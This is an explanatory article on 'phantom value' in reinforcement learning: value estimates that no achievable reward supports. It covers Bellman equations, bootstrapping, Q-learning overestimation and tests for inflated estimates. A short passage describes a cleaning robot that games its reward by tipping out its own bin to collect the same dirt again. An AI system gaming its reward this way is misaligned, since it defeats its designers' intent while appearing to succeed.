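# Phantom value: learned value estimates that no reward supports

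## How an agent learns values from its own estimates

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to make a sequence of decisions from numerical feedback, called reward. Reward often comes long after the decisions that earned it. For example, a chess program rewarded only for winning has to work out which of its forty moves contributed to the win. Many agents handle this delay by estimating how much reward will follow each situation, and they improve these estimates largely by comparing them with one another. This usually works well, but it can produce phantom value, which is an estimate, or part of one, that no obtainable reward supports.

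### States, rewards and returns

At each time step, the agent is in some *state* $s$ and takes an *action* $a$. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a *reward* $r$, which is a single number, and a new state $s'$. The state should contain everything that affects what happens next. Murphy (2024) points out in *Reinforcement Learning* that this is a simplifying assumption, because an agent's observations may show only part of the world. A *policy* $\pi$ is a rule that gives the action the agent takes in each state, or the probability of each action. Some tasks come in episodes, such as single games, that each end at a terminal state. Other tasks continue without end.

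The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of future rewards with each one multiplied by a *discount factor* $\gamma$ once for every step of delay:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \cdots$$

The designer chooses the discount factor $\gamma$, which lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 that arrives two steps later counts for 0.81. A factor below 1 also keeps the return finite when the task never ends. For example, a reward of 1 on every step gives a return of $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 at $\gamma = 0.9$.

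Chance usually has a hand in what happens, so the same state can lead to different returns on different occasions. The *value* of a state under a policy is the average, or expected, return of an agent that starts there and follows the policy. The *action value* is the same thing for an agent that first takes a particular action and follows the policy afterwards:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s], \qquad Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_\pi[G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a]$$

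A value therefore depends on both the state and the policy. A room next to the exit of a maze has a high value under a policy that leads to the exit and a low value under one that leads away from it.

These definitions describe true values, which the agent does not have. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the difficulty of the whole subject to the fact that value is not directly observed. The agent receives rewards one at a time and has only estimates of value, written $V(s)$ and $Q(s,a)$ without the superscript. It can check these estimates only against rewards and other estimates.

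### The Bellman equations

The return has a useful property: it equals the first reward plus the discounted return from the next step on, $G_t = r_t + \gamma G_{t+1}$. Taking averages on both sides gives the Bellman equation for a fixed policy, named after Richard Bellman, whose work of 1957 founded dynamic programming:

$$V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r + \gamma V^\pi(s')\,\big]$$

The value of a state is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the actions the policy might choose and the states that might follow.

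There is a second version for the best possible policy. Its values carry a star, and the average over the policy's actions gives way to a maximum over all the actions open to the agent:

$$V^*(s) = \max_a \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma V^*(s') \mid s,a\,\big], \qquad Q^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q^*(s',a') \mid s,a\,\big]$$

An agent that had $Q^*$ could act optimally without a model of how the environment works, by taking the action with the largest value in each state. Choosing the action with the highest current estimate is called acting *greedily*.

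Both equations are consistency conditions that relate values to other values and include reward only one step at a time. For a problem with finitely many states and a discount factor below 1, the true values are the only ones that satisfy the equation in every state. When the rewards and transition probabilities are known, a simple procedure called value iteration approaches these values. It starts with any numbers, computes the right-hand side for every state, uses the results as the new estimates, and repeats. Murphy gives the guarantee that each sweep multiplies the largest error in the table of estimates by $\gamma$ or less. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a largest error of 10 falls below 1 after 22 sweeps.

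### Learning from single steps

An agent usually does not know the transition probabilities. It has only experience, a stream of steps of the form "in $s$, took $a$, received $r$, arrived in $s'$". *Temporal-difference learning*, which Richard Sutton formalized in 1988, applies the Bellman equation to one such step at a time:

$$V(s) \leftarrow V(s) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)\,\big]$$

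The quantity $r + \gamma V(s')$ is the *target*, the number the update moves the estimate towards. The bracketed term, target minus current estimate, is the temporal-difference error. The *step size* $\alpha$, also called the learning rate, sets the fraction of that error the update removes. At $\alpha = 1$ the target replaces the old estimate, and at $\alpha = 0.1$ the estimate moves a tenth of the way to the target. Small steps average out the randomness of individual transitions. When $s'$ is terminal, no further reward can follow, so the target is $r$ alone. Murphy notes that code must handle this case explicitly.

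The target contains an estimate. Updating one estimate towards another in this way is *bootstrapping*, and everything distinctive about temporal-difference learning comes from it.

To learn how to act, an agent needs action values. Watkins (1989), in *Learning from Delayed Rewards*, a Cambridge doctoral thesis, treated reinforcement learning as dynamic programming done incrementally and introduced *Q-learning*, whose update follows the Bellman equation for the best policy:

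$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \alpha\big[\,r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\,\big]$$

In Q-learning, the target is the reward plus the discounted estimate of the best next action, whether or not the agent takes that action. Taking the highest estimate also biases the target upward when the estimates are noisy. SARSA, a closely related method, uses the estimate of the action the agent actually takes next. Suppose the agent gets a reward of 0 for moving into a state where one action has an estimate of 0.9 and the other an estimate of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. If the agent then tries the poor action as an experiment, the target for the move is 0 under SARSA and 0.81 under Q-learning.

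Such experiments are necessary because the update changes only the entries for actions the agent has tried. Agents commonly act greedily most of the time and at random with a small probability. The thesis sketched a proof that Q-learning converges, and Watkins and Peter Dayan published a detailed one in 1992. The estimates converge to $Q^*$ if the agent has a separate table entry for every state and action, tries every action in every state infinitely often, and shrinks the step size at a suitable rate.

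### A chain of three states

Murphy uses a small example to show how the estimates change. Three states are in a row with an exit at each end, and the agent can move up or down. Entering the lower exit gives a reward of 1, and all other moves give 0. All estimates start at 0, the discount factor is 0.9, and the step size is 1, so each update replaces the old estimate with the target.

In the first episode the agent moves back and forth between the upper two states before it reaches the third and leaves by the lower exit. Every update before the last has a target of $0 + 0.9 \times 0 = 0$ and changes nothing. The last update has a target of 1, so the third state's estimate becomes 1. In the second episode the agent goes straight down. The first state's estimate stays at 0 because the second state's estimate is still 0 when the first is updated. The second state's estimate then becomes $0 +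 0.9 \times 1 = 0.9$. In the third episode the first state's estimate becomes $0 + 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$.

| Estimate for moving down | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After episode 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| After episode 2 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| After episode 3 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1 |

These are the correct values, and further episodes don't change them, because every target now equals the current estimate. A smaller step size slows learning but leads to the same values. With $\alpha = 0.5$ and an agent that always moves down, three episodes bring the estimates to about 0.10, 0.45 and 0.88, and later episodes move them towards 0.81, 0.9 and 1. Moving the wrong way also acquires a value. The value of going up from the third state ends up at 0.81, since the agent can turn round and still collect the reward, two steps later than if it had moved down.

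The discount factor makes the estimates useful for choosing actions. At $\gamma = 0$, only the move into the lower exit would have any value, so the estimates wouldn't guide the agent in the first two states. At $\gamma = 1$, moving up from the first state would still be worth 0, because it ends the episode at the upper exit, but every other action would be worth 1, because the agent can still reach the lower exit. Up and down would therefore have the same value in the second and third states. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the estimates rise towards the lower exit, and a greedy agent takes the shortest path there.

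The update that set the first state's estimate to 0.81 used only a reward of 0 and the 0.9 stored for the second state. The reward of 1 had gone into the third state's estimate two episodes earlier, and later updates carried its effect back one state at a time, shrinking it by a tenth at each move. The same 0.81 could result from a reward of 1 two steps later, a reward of 0.9 one step later, an immediate reward of 0.81, an even chance of 1.62 or nothing, or an initial setting that no update has yet changed. Nothing in the table distinguishes these cases, and the agent can act without distinguishing them because the greedy rule only compares the sizes of the estimates.

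### Why agents do not wait for the full return

An agent can learn values without bootstrapping by using the *Monte Carlo* method. It follows its policy to the end of the episode, adds up the discounted rewards it received, and uses that sum as the target. The target therefore includes none of the agent's own value estimates.

Murphy gives two reasons for preferring the bootstrapped target to the full return. First, a full return is available only when the episode ends, so the agent learns nothing until then, and in a task without episodes it has to cut the sum off at an arbitrary point. Second, a full return has high variance. It adds up many random rewards from many random transitions, so two visits to the same state can give very different totals, and the agent needs many visits before the average settles. Suppose that the reward on every step carries independent noise with a variance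 of 1 and that the discount factor is 0.99. The noise in a return over infinitely many steps then has a variance of $1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \cdots$, or about 50. The one-step target includes the noise of only one reward, with a variance of 1, and replaces the later rewards with a stored estimate that already averages over many earlier visits.

The cost is that the stored estimate may be wrong, and the target passes its error on. Monte Carlo targets are noisy but correct on average for the policy that produced them, whereas a bootstrapped target is only as good as the estimate inside it. Between the extremes lie *n-step* targets, which add up $n$ real rewards before falling back on an estimate:

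$$r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{n-1} r_{t+n-1} + \gamma^n V(s_{t+n})$$

In the three-state chain, a three-step target for the first state includes the actual reward of 1, with a weight of 0.81, so that state would reach its correct value on the first direct walk to the exit. On longer tasks the stored estimate keeps most of its influence, with a weight of 0.97 in a three-step target at a discount factor of 0.99.

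### Networks, stored experience and fixed data

A table with one entry per state is infeasible when the state is a screen image or the joint angles of a robot. Agents for such tasks use *function approximation*, computing values with a parameterized function, usually a neural network, that has far fewer adjustable numbers (weights) than there are possible states. Training adjusts the weights to move the output for the current state towards the target. Because all states share the weights, the outputs for other states move as well. This lets an agent make sensible estimates for images it has never seen, but it also means that an update can shift the estimate from which the agent computed the target.

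The deep Q-network (DQN), an influential 2015 agent that learned to outperform humans at various Atari games, combined Q-learning with a neural network and two techniques that have since become standard. *Experience replay* stores the agent's transitions in a buffer and trains on random samples of them, so that each transition is used many times and successive training examples are less alike. A *target network* is a second copy of the value network that is used to compute targets and stays fixed between occasional updates. In a common variant, each training update instead moves the copy's weights about 0.1 per cent of the way towards the main network's.

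Q-learning needs the largest action value in each next state. This is easy to find when there are only a few actions, such as the positions of a joystick, but hard when the action is continuous, such as the force on a motor. *Actor-critic* methods use two networks, a *critic* that estimates values and an *actor* that chooses actions. One such method, DDPG, adjusts the actor towards the action with the highest estimated value, then uses the critic's estimate for the actor's chosen action in place of the maximum.

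Learning is *on-policy* when the agent evaluates the same policy that generates its data, and *off-policy* when it learns about one policy from data that another produced. Singh et al. describe off-policy methods as ones whose updates may use hypothetical actions, meaning actions the agent did not execute. Q-learning does this whenever the action with the highest estimated value is not the one the agent takes next, so it can learn from a replay buffer full of an earlier policy's choices.

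*Offline learning* is the extreme case. The analyst receives a fixed log and cannot change the decisions that produced it, but must still find a decision rule with high value (Rawat 2026, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*). A hospital's treatment records are one such log. The learner can estimate the value of a treatment that no doctor in the records gave, but it cannot try the treatment and see what follows.

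## What it means for a value to have no reward behind it

A value estimate predicts an average return. Phantom value is the amount by which the estimate exceeds the highest average return the agent could get from any policy. This definition does not depend on what caused the excess, so an estimate that the agent computed entirely from real rewards can still contain phantom value.

### The definition

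The standard of comparison is the best average return available to the agent. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, write it as a maximum over policies:

$$Q^*(s,a) = \max_\pi Q^\pi(s,a)$$

This is the same $Q^*$ that solves the Bellman equation for the best policy. The phantom value $\Phi$ of an estimate is its excess over $Q^*$, or zero if there is no excess:

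$$\Phi(s,a) = \max\{0,\; Q(s,a) - Q^*(s,a)\}$$

For a state value, $V^*(s)$ replaces $Q^*(s,a)$. In the three-state chain, the best return after moving down from the first state is 0.81. An estimate of 2 for that move contains 1.19 of phantom value, while an estimate of 0.5 is wrong but contains none because it is below 0.81.

Phantom value is judged against the return of the best policy, which may differ from the one the agent follows. Suppose the agent in the chain moves up or down at random. Moving down from the first state is then worth only about 0.34, because the agent often turns back and leaves by the wrong exit. An estimate of 0.81 far exceeds this agent's expected return, but it contains no phantom value because an agent that always moved down would earn 0.81.

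The only policies that count are those the agent can carry out with the information it has. If a prize of 1 is equally likely to be behind either of two doors and the agent cannot see which, always picking the right door would earn 1, but the agent has no way to do that. The best it can average is 0.5, so an estimate of 1 includes 0.5 of phantom value.

Even a small or negative estimate can contain phantom value. If every step gives a negative reward, the best return from some state may be −5, and an estimate of −2 then contains 3 of phantom value. If the environment has no reward at all, $Q^*$ is zero everywhere, and any positive estimate is entirely phantom value.

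### Unrolling an estimate

The Bellman equation shows where an excess can hide. Suppose the estimates satisfy the equation for some policy $\pi$ in every state. Replacing the next state's estimate by its own reward and successor, and repeating this until the sum contains $k$ rewards, gives

$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \cdots + \gamma^{k-1} r_{t+k-1} + \gamma^k V(s_{t+k})\,\big]$$

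The estimate is now a sum of $k$ discounted rewards and one leftover estimate, the same split as in an $n$-step target. The true value $V^\pi$ satisfies an identical equation with its own leftover. Subtracting one from the other cancels the rewards:

$$V(s_t) - V^\pi(s_t) = \gamma^k\, \mathbb{E}_\pi\big[\,V(s_{t+k}) - V^\pi(s_{t+k})\,\big]$$

For any $k$, all of the error is in the leftover. The estimate is therefore correct only if the leftover is correct on average for some $k$, or if its discounted error goes to zero as $k$ grows.

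The leftover becomes correct when an episode ends, because a terminal state has a value of zero. In a task without episodes, discounting has to shrink the leftover's error, and this can be slow. If no estimate is wrong by more than 100, the leftover contributes an error of at most about 0.5 after 50 steps with a discount factor of 0.9, but up to about 60 with a discount factor of 0.99.

Discounting alone does not rule out phantom value, because the estimates can grow from one state to the next. In an endless corridor with no reward and a discount factor of 0.9, the estimates for successive states could be 1, 1.11, 1.23 and so on, each one ninth larger than the last. Every estimate equals 0.9 times the next, so the Bellman equation holds in every state. The discounted estimate that remains after unrolling any number of steps is still 1, and no reward at any distance supports the value of 1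 at the entrance. A finite table rules this out when the discount factor is below 1. With no reward, a positive largest entry would have to equal 0.9 times an entry no larger than itself, which is impossible. This argument fails when the discount factor is 1.

### What a table entry consists of

Consistent estimates are the end point of learning, and an agent acts on its estimates long before then. For a table, it is possible to list everything that can go into an entry at any moment. The Q-learning update, rearranged, is

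$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\, r + \alpha\gamma\, Q(s',a^*)$$

where $a^*$ is the action with the highest estimate in the next state.

Every entry in the table is always a weighted sum of initial numbers and rewards the agent has received. This is true before learning starts, when each entry is its own initial number. Each update changes one entry by multiplying its old sum by $1-\alpha$, then adding $\alpha$ times the new reward and $\alpha\gamma$ times the sum stored in another entry. The maximum only determines which other entry is used, so the result is again a weighted sum of initial numbers and received rewards. By induction, every entry keeps this form after any number of updates.

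The same step limits the weights. Let $w_0$ be the total weight on initial numbers in some entry and $w_r$ the total weight on rewards. Then

$$w_0 + (1-\gamma)\,w_r \le 1$$

Initially, $w_0$ is 1 and $w_r$ is 0. In an update, the old entry contributes at most $1-\alpha$ to the left-hand side, the next state's entry at most $\alpha\gamma$, and the new reward $\alpha(1-\gamma)$. These add up to 1. If the next state is terminal, its entry contributes nothing and the total is smaller.

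A table that starts at zero and receives no reward stays at zero, so phantom value in a table has to come from initial estimates that were too high or from rewards that were better than average.

The chain shows how the mixture changes. Suppose an agent that always moves down learns state values by temporal-difference learning, with a discount factor of 0.9, a step size of 0.5, and every estimate starting at 10. After two walks to the exit, the table contains the following.

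| State | Estimate | Part from initial numbers | Part from the reward | Best return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9.025 | 9.025 | 0 | 0.81 |
| Second | 7.225 | 7 | 0.225 | 0.9 |
| Third | 3.25 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 1 |

The reward has reached the third state's estimate twice and the second state's once. The first state's estimate has been updated twice, but both updates used only initial numbers.

*Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) contains the same kind of expansion for a version of Q-learning in which episodes last $H$ steps and every reward lies between 0 and 1. Every entry starts at $H$, the largest return an episode could possibly give. After an agent has tried an action $t$ times in some state, its entry is

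$$Q = \alpha_t^0 H + \sum_{i=1}^{t} \alpha_t^i\,\big[\,r + V_i + b_i\,\big]$$

Here $V_i$ is the estimate for the next state at the time of the $i$-th trial, $b_i$ is a bonus that encourages exploration, and the weights $\alpha_t^0, \ldots, \alpha_t^t$ add up to 1. The weight on the entry's own initial number is the product of $1-\alpha_j$ over all the trials so far. The algorithm uses a step size of $(H+1)/(H+t)$ on the $t$-th trial, which equals 1 on the first trial, so this weight is zero from then on. With a constant step size of 0.1, the weight is still about 0.35 after ten trials and never reaches exactly zero.

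Even at a step size of 1, an update can bring in other entries' initial values through $V_i$. If the agent has not yet tried any action in the next state, $V_i$ is $H$, and the update copies that untested value back one step.

### Approximation error as a third input

With a neural network in place of the table, the agent can no longer change one entry and leave the rest alone. Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger (2018), in *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods*, start from the fact that a network never satisfies the Bellman equation exactly. Each estimate differs from its target by some residual $\delta$:

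$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[Q(s',a')\big] - \delta(s,a)$$

Unrolling this to the end of an episode at time $T$ gives

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{i=t}^{T} \gamma^{\,i-t}\,(r_i - \delta_i)\Big]$$

The network's output is therefore the expected return minus the expected discounted sum of the residuals along the way. A negative residual, where the output is above its own target, raises the value just as a reward would. If the output is 0.1 above its target on every step and the discount factor is 0.99, the estimate in a long task is about 10 too high, even if the task has no reward. Residuals that vary in sign largely cancel. Fujimoto and colleagues point out that each training update reduces the error only on a small batch of transitions, with no guarantee about the others.

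The limit on the weights also fails with a network, because an update can raise the target it moves the estimate toward. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, warns that estimates can become unbounded when an agent combines function approximation, bootstrapping and off-policy learning. In some small examples, they grow forever even though every reward is zero.

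### Source and justification

The *provenance* of a value estimate is the received rewards, initial numbers and approximation errors that went into it over the agent's history. The estimate has a *justification* if some policy would earn that much on average. Justification depends on the environment, so it can't be fully established from a training log.

A value estimate can come entirely from real rewards and still contain phantom value. For example, a slot machine that costs 1 to play and pays out 11 once in twenty plays loses the player 0.45 per play on average. An agent that wins on its first play receives a net reward of 10, and if it estimates the value of playing by its average result so far, its estimate is 10. That is 10.45 too high, and the excess is phantom value. It would take ten losses in a row to bring the average down to zero. Q-learning also built the inflated roulette values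 in van Hasselt's *Double Q-learning* (2010) from real payouts.

All four combinations are possible:

| | Some policy would earn it | No policy would earn it |
|---|---|---|
| **Built from rewards** | 0.81 for the first state of the chain after training | 10 for the slot machine after one win |
| **Built from something else** | 0.81 for the same state because the designer happened to start it there | 1 at the entrance of the endless corridor without rewards |

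The extreme case of phantom value is at the bottom right, where the estimate neither comes from a reward nor is justified by a return. Most real estimates are mixtures. In the chain that started at 10, a little of the second state's estimate after two walks came from reward, and a large part was left over from the initial values. The return justified 0.9 of that estimate, but only because the estimate happened to be higher than 0.9.

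The distinction also affects how the excess can be removed. Playing the slot machine more brings the average towards −0.45, because the estimate's only problem is that it comes from too few plays. But updating a network more may not help at all if the network's own errors feed into the estimate.

### Values that resemble phantom value

A state can have a high value even if entering it gives no reward. This is *instrumental value*, which temporal-difference learning is meant to estimate. The second state of the chain, for example, has a value of 0.9 because the exit is two moves away. Its phantom value is zero because the reward does lie ahead.

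An *outdated value* was right when the agent learned it. If the designer removes the reward at the lower exit, the table still contains 0.81, 0.9 and 1 until the agent goes back and finds no reward. These estimates exceed what any policy would earn now, so to exclude them, phantom value is defined as an excess over the best return in the environment that produced the data. Fresh experience corrects an outdated value, but the process that produced a phantom value may produce it again from the same kind of experience.

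Designers sometimes inflate value estimates on purpose. With *optimistic starting values*, every estimate might begin at 5 in a task where no action gives a reward above 2. Each trial lowers the estimate of the action the agent tried, so even a greedy agent moves on to the others. An *exploration bonus* also encourages exploration, but its size depends on how often the agent has tried something. It might add 0.5 to the value of a corridor after one visit and 0.05 after a hundred. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* uses a bonus that shrinks this way, in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of trials, and proves that with high probability the bonus keeps every estimate at or above $Q^*$ while the gap closes.

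By the formula, an exploration bonus and the overestimation in Q-learning are both phantom value for as long as they last, but they differ in which estimates they raise. A bonus raises estimates the agent has little evidence about, and gathering that evidence removes it. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver contrast this with Q-learning's overestimation, which appears only after an update and so amounts to "overoptimism in the face of apparent certainty". That overestimation is not directed to the places where exploration would be useful.

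Finally, a value can accurately predict a badly chosen reward. A cleaning robot that earns a point for each piece of dirt it picks up may learn to assign a high value to tipping out its own bin, because it can then pick up the same dirt again. The designer did not want this, but the robot will receive the points, so the estimate contains no phantom value. The mistake is in the reward function, and a more accurate estimate of the return would only make the robot more likely to tip out the bin.

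### Testing an estimate against a ceiling

In a small environment with known rewards and transitions, value iteration computes $Q^*$, and subtracting it from the learned estimate gives the phantom value. In other cases $Q^*$ is unknown, and only partial tests are available.

The cheapest is a ceiling. If no reward is larger than some positive number $R_{\max}$, no return can exceed that of an agent that receives $R_{\max}$ on every step:

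$$\frac{R_{\max}}{1-\gamma}$$

If a value estimate exceeds a known upper bound on the return, at least the excess is phantom value. Checking for this requires no new experience and no knowledge of the best policy.

Thrun and Schwartz (1993) reported an early example in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a simulated robot to reach a goal past an obstacle, with a reward of 1 for arriving and −1 for a collision. The reward of 1 comes only once, at the end, so no true value in this task can exceed 1 at any discount factor. With one type of network, the learned values frequently exceeded their targets by 10 or more.

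van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning and the Deadly Triad*, applied the test on a large scale. They trained variants of DQN on 57 Atari games, with 336 combinations of settings and three runs of each per game. The rewards lay between −1 and 1 and the discount factor was 0.99, so the ceiling was 100. They called any estimate beyond 100 in size *soft divergence*. It occurred in 61 per cent of the runs with plain Q-learning targets. Estimates often climbed past a million, and then typically came back below 100, and none of the runs grew without limit.

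The results also fit the unrolled equation, in which more real rewards leave less weight on the leftover estimate. With plain Q-learning, 94 per cent of runs exceeded the ceiling when the target contained one real reward, and 21 per cent did when it contained ten. Thrun and Schwartz had predicted a reduction of this kind, but its size is more surprising, since the weight on the leftover estimate falls only from 0.99 to 0.90. This small difference has a large effect because the weight applies again at every update.

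An estimate below the ceiling of 100 may still be mostly phantom value. van Hasselt, Doron and colleagues note that attainable values in these games are usually much smaller than 100, so an estimate of 60 counts as stable even where the best policy earns 5. Their percentages are therefore a lower bound on how many runs contained phantom value, and a run whose estimates fell back below 100 had not necessarily become accurate.

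For a table, the limit on the weights means that if every initial value is at or below the ceiling, no estimate can rise above it, whatever the agent experiences. A lucky run on the slot machine can't push its estimate past the ceiling, because each win is still a possible reward. An estimate above the ceiling therefore points to initial values that were too high or to function approximation. An algorithm can also enforce the ceiling directly. The one in *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* replaces any state value above $H$ with $H$, which limits the size of an overestimate but doesn't remove the underlying error.

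### Comparing estimates with real returns

A more informative test is to run the agent from a given state many times and average the full returns. Each run, called a rollout, gives the same sum as a Monte Carlo target, so errors from bootstrapping can't affect the average.

van Hasselt, Guez and Silver did this for DQN on 49 Atari games. During training they recorded the network's highest action value in each state, averaged over evaluation phases of 125,000 steps. After training they ran the best policy the agent had learned and averaged the discounted return from every state it visited. Without overestimation, the two numbers should agree at the end of training. DQN's estimates were too high in all 49 games, by varying amounts. Fujimoto and colleagues made the same comparison for DDPG on two simulated walking robots. They set the average estimate over 10,000 states against the average return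 of 1,000 episodes under the current policy, starting from states in the replay buffer, and found a clear overestimate.

These experiments measure the excess over what the agent's own policy earns, which is larger than phantom value whenever a better policy exists:

$$Q - Q^\pi = (Q - Q^*) + (Q^* - Q^\pi)$$

The last term is the shortfall of the agent's policy. In the Atari games that van Hasselt, Guez and Silver plot, a modified version of DQN often learned policies that earned more than DQN's. This suggests that part of DQN's measured excess was policy shortfall, though the two agents' averages covered different states. The values above a million in the ceiling experiments do not have this ambiguity.

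Phantom value is always an overestimate. If an estimate is no higher than the average return of the agent's policy from the same state and action, it contains no phantom value, because that policy earns at least that much. A higher estimate may or may not contain phantom value.

The test can also miss phantom value. An average over many states can look right when the estimates are 5 too high in half of them and 5 too low in the other half. Rollouts check only the states they start from or pass through and, unless the experimenter forces the first move, only the actions the policy selects. With few rollouts, chance can mislead the experimenter as it misled the agent. Ten plays of the slot machine show a profit about 40 per cent of the time. A rollout that stops after 100 steps at a discount factor of 0.99 leaves out rewards that carry up to 37 per cent of the total weight. When an agent learns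 from fixed records, such as a hospital's, the test may not be available, because it requires carrying out the policy.

### Training on with no reward

A third test follows from the definition. The experimenter copies the trained estimates and the stored transitions, sets every reward in the copy to zero, and continues training the copied estimates with the same update rule. No policy can earn any reward in the altered data, so the correct value of every state is zero. If the estimates are stored in a table, the discount factor is below 1, and the transitions cover every state and action, all the estimates shrink towards zero, including those that the original rewards justified.

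If an estimate stays high or rises, something other than reward must be supporting it. Perhaps no stored transition updates the estimate, so it keeps its initial value or a generalization from other states. Approximation error may also push the estimate up through its own target. The test uses only stored data, so it would work on the hospital's records.

Setting the rewards to zero and continuing to train tests where an estimate came from, but not whether it is justified. The slot machine's estimate of 10 is not well founded, yet it falls to zero as soon as the payouts do, as a well-founded estimate would. A starting estimate of 0.81 that happens to be correct looks suspect because it does not change if the data never update it. When the discount factor is close to 1, justified values also fade slowly, so the experimenter has to train long enough to tell a slow decline from none.

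Penalties cause a different problem. The state with a best return of −5 and an estimate of −2 has 3 of phantom value. When all the costs are set to zero, its correct value becomes 0 and the estimate rises from −2 to 0, so the excess no longer shows.

Setting the rewards to zero can also change the process being examined. The estimates determine which action has the highest value in each state, and the targets use the estimates for those actions. As the rewarded estimates fall, the targets shift to other actions, and a network's errors shift with them. The copy may therefore lose an excess that rewards had helped sustain, or develop one that the original lacked. A stable excess in the copy is good evidence that it needs no reward to sustain it, while a decline to zero is weaker evidence that the original estimate was sound.

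## Reward-free loops that satisfy the Bellman equation

Temporal-difference learning changes an estimate only when it differs from its target, so learning stops once all the estimates match their targets. In a finite table with a discount factor below 1, estimates that all match their targets are correct. Without discounting, they can all match exactly and still contain any amount of phantom value.

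### A loop with one exit

Take a single state with two actions. Leaving ends the episode and gives a reward of $b$. Staying gives no reward and returns the agent to the same state. With a discount factor of 1, the Bellman equation for the best policy is

$$V = \max(b,\; V)$$

Every $V$ of at least $b$ satisfies this equation. If $b$ is 1, the true value is 1, because the agent can leave at any time and staying earns nothing. An estimate of 10 then contains 9 of phantom value. But the target for staying is $0 + 10$, which equals the estimate, so the temporal-difference error is zero. Unrolling the estimate over 1,000 steps gives 1,000 rewards of zero plus the same estimate of 10, undiscounted.

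In this loop, value iteration corrects estimates that are too low but leaves the others unchanged. An estimate that starts at 0 reaches 1 in one sweep, while one that starts at 10 stays at 10 after every sweep.

The three-state chain behaves the same way at a discount factor of 1 if every estimate starts at 10. With a step size of 1, the estimate for the lower exit drops to 1 when the agent first tries it. The moves between states keep their estimates of 10, because each leads to a state that still has a move estimated at 10. From then on, a greedy agent walks up and down the chain forever and never collects the reward.

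An agent with the correct value can still choose the wrong action. At $V = 1$, leaving is worth 1 and staying is worth $0 + 1$, so a greedy agent that breaks the tie in favour of staying earns nothing. *Regular Policies in Abstract Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas, 2016) shows that this tie can also make policy iteration oscillate between staying and leaving without converging. Policy iteration alternates between computing a policy's values and switching to the actions that look best under them.

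A loop with no exit is worse, because its estimate has no lower limit either. Xuan, Bozkurt and colleagues (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Solution for the Bellman Equation of LTL Objectives*, found this problem in a method for training agents to follow rules written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for requirements such as "keep returning to the charger". The method rewards the agent in states that count towards the rule and uses one discount factor there and another everywhere else. Several earlier papers had allowed the second factor to be 1. In their example, one action leads to a rewarded state with a value of 1, and the other leads to a dead end that returns to itself without reward. With a discount factor of 1, the equation for the dead end is $V = V$, which any number solves, so the agent prefers the dead end if its estimate happens to be 2.

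Xuan and colleagues prove that, for a given policy, the true solution to the Bellman equation is the only one if the second discount factor is below 1 or if every dead end has a value of 0. A table that starts at zero meets the second condition. With other starting values, someone has to know which states are dead ends to set their values to 0.

A penalty for moving doesn't remove the extra solutions if the agent can still stay put without a penalty. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) gives an example with two states, in which staying gives a reward of 0 and switching to the other state gives −1. Both true values are 0, but the Bellman equation holds for any two values that differ by at most 1, such as 0 and 1. With those estimates, switching from the lower-valued state to the higher one is worth $-1 + 1 = 0$, the same as staying. A greedy agent could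 therefore switch and take the penalty, even though the other state is no better.

### The smallest and largest solutions

*Proper Policies in Infinite-State Stochastic Shortest Path Problems* (Bertsekas, 2017) states a general result on these problems in terms of costs. A cost is a negative reward, so a total cost of $J$ is a value of $-J$, and the lowest cost corresponds to the highest value. The paper considers undiscounted problems in which no cost is negative and the agent can stop at a destination where it incurs no further cost. A *proper* policy reaches the destination in a finite number of steps on average.

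The Bellman equation in such a problem can have many solutions. Suppose that the cost of a step has an upper limit and that some policy reaches the destination in an average number of steps that stays below a fixed limit, wherever it starts. Among the solutions that are bounded and never negative, the smallest is the lowest cost that any policy achieves, and the largest is the lowest cost that a proper policy achieves. Value iteration converges to the largest solution if it starts at or above it, and to the smallest if it starts at zero and each state has finitely many actions.

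Translating this into rewards reverses the order. If leaving the one-state loop gives a reward of −1, then $b$ is −1 and the equation is $V = \max(-1, V)$. Bertsekas's theorem covers the solutions from −1 to 0. The upper end is the value of staying forever, which is the best policy here. The lower end is the best an agent can do if it has to leave. Value iteration that starts at 0 stays there, and if it starts at −5 it goes to −1.

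None of these solutions contains phantom value, since none is above 0. The theorem covers only total costs of zero or more, which excludes positive values. A planner who knows that every reward is a penalty can reasonably exclude them, but a learner's table may contain any numbers, and $V = 10$ also solves $V = \max(-1, V)$.

The 2016 paper by Bertsekas covers the case where a loop is free and the exit has a negative cost, which is a positive reward. The true value is the exit reward, but if the starting value is higher, value iteration never lowers it.

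### Charging for each step

One repair is to make staying cost something. If each step in the loop costs $c$, the equation becomes

$$V = \max(b,\; V - c)$$

No number equals itself minus a positive cost, so the only solution is $V = b$.

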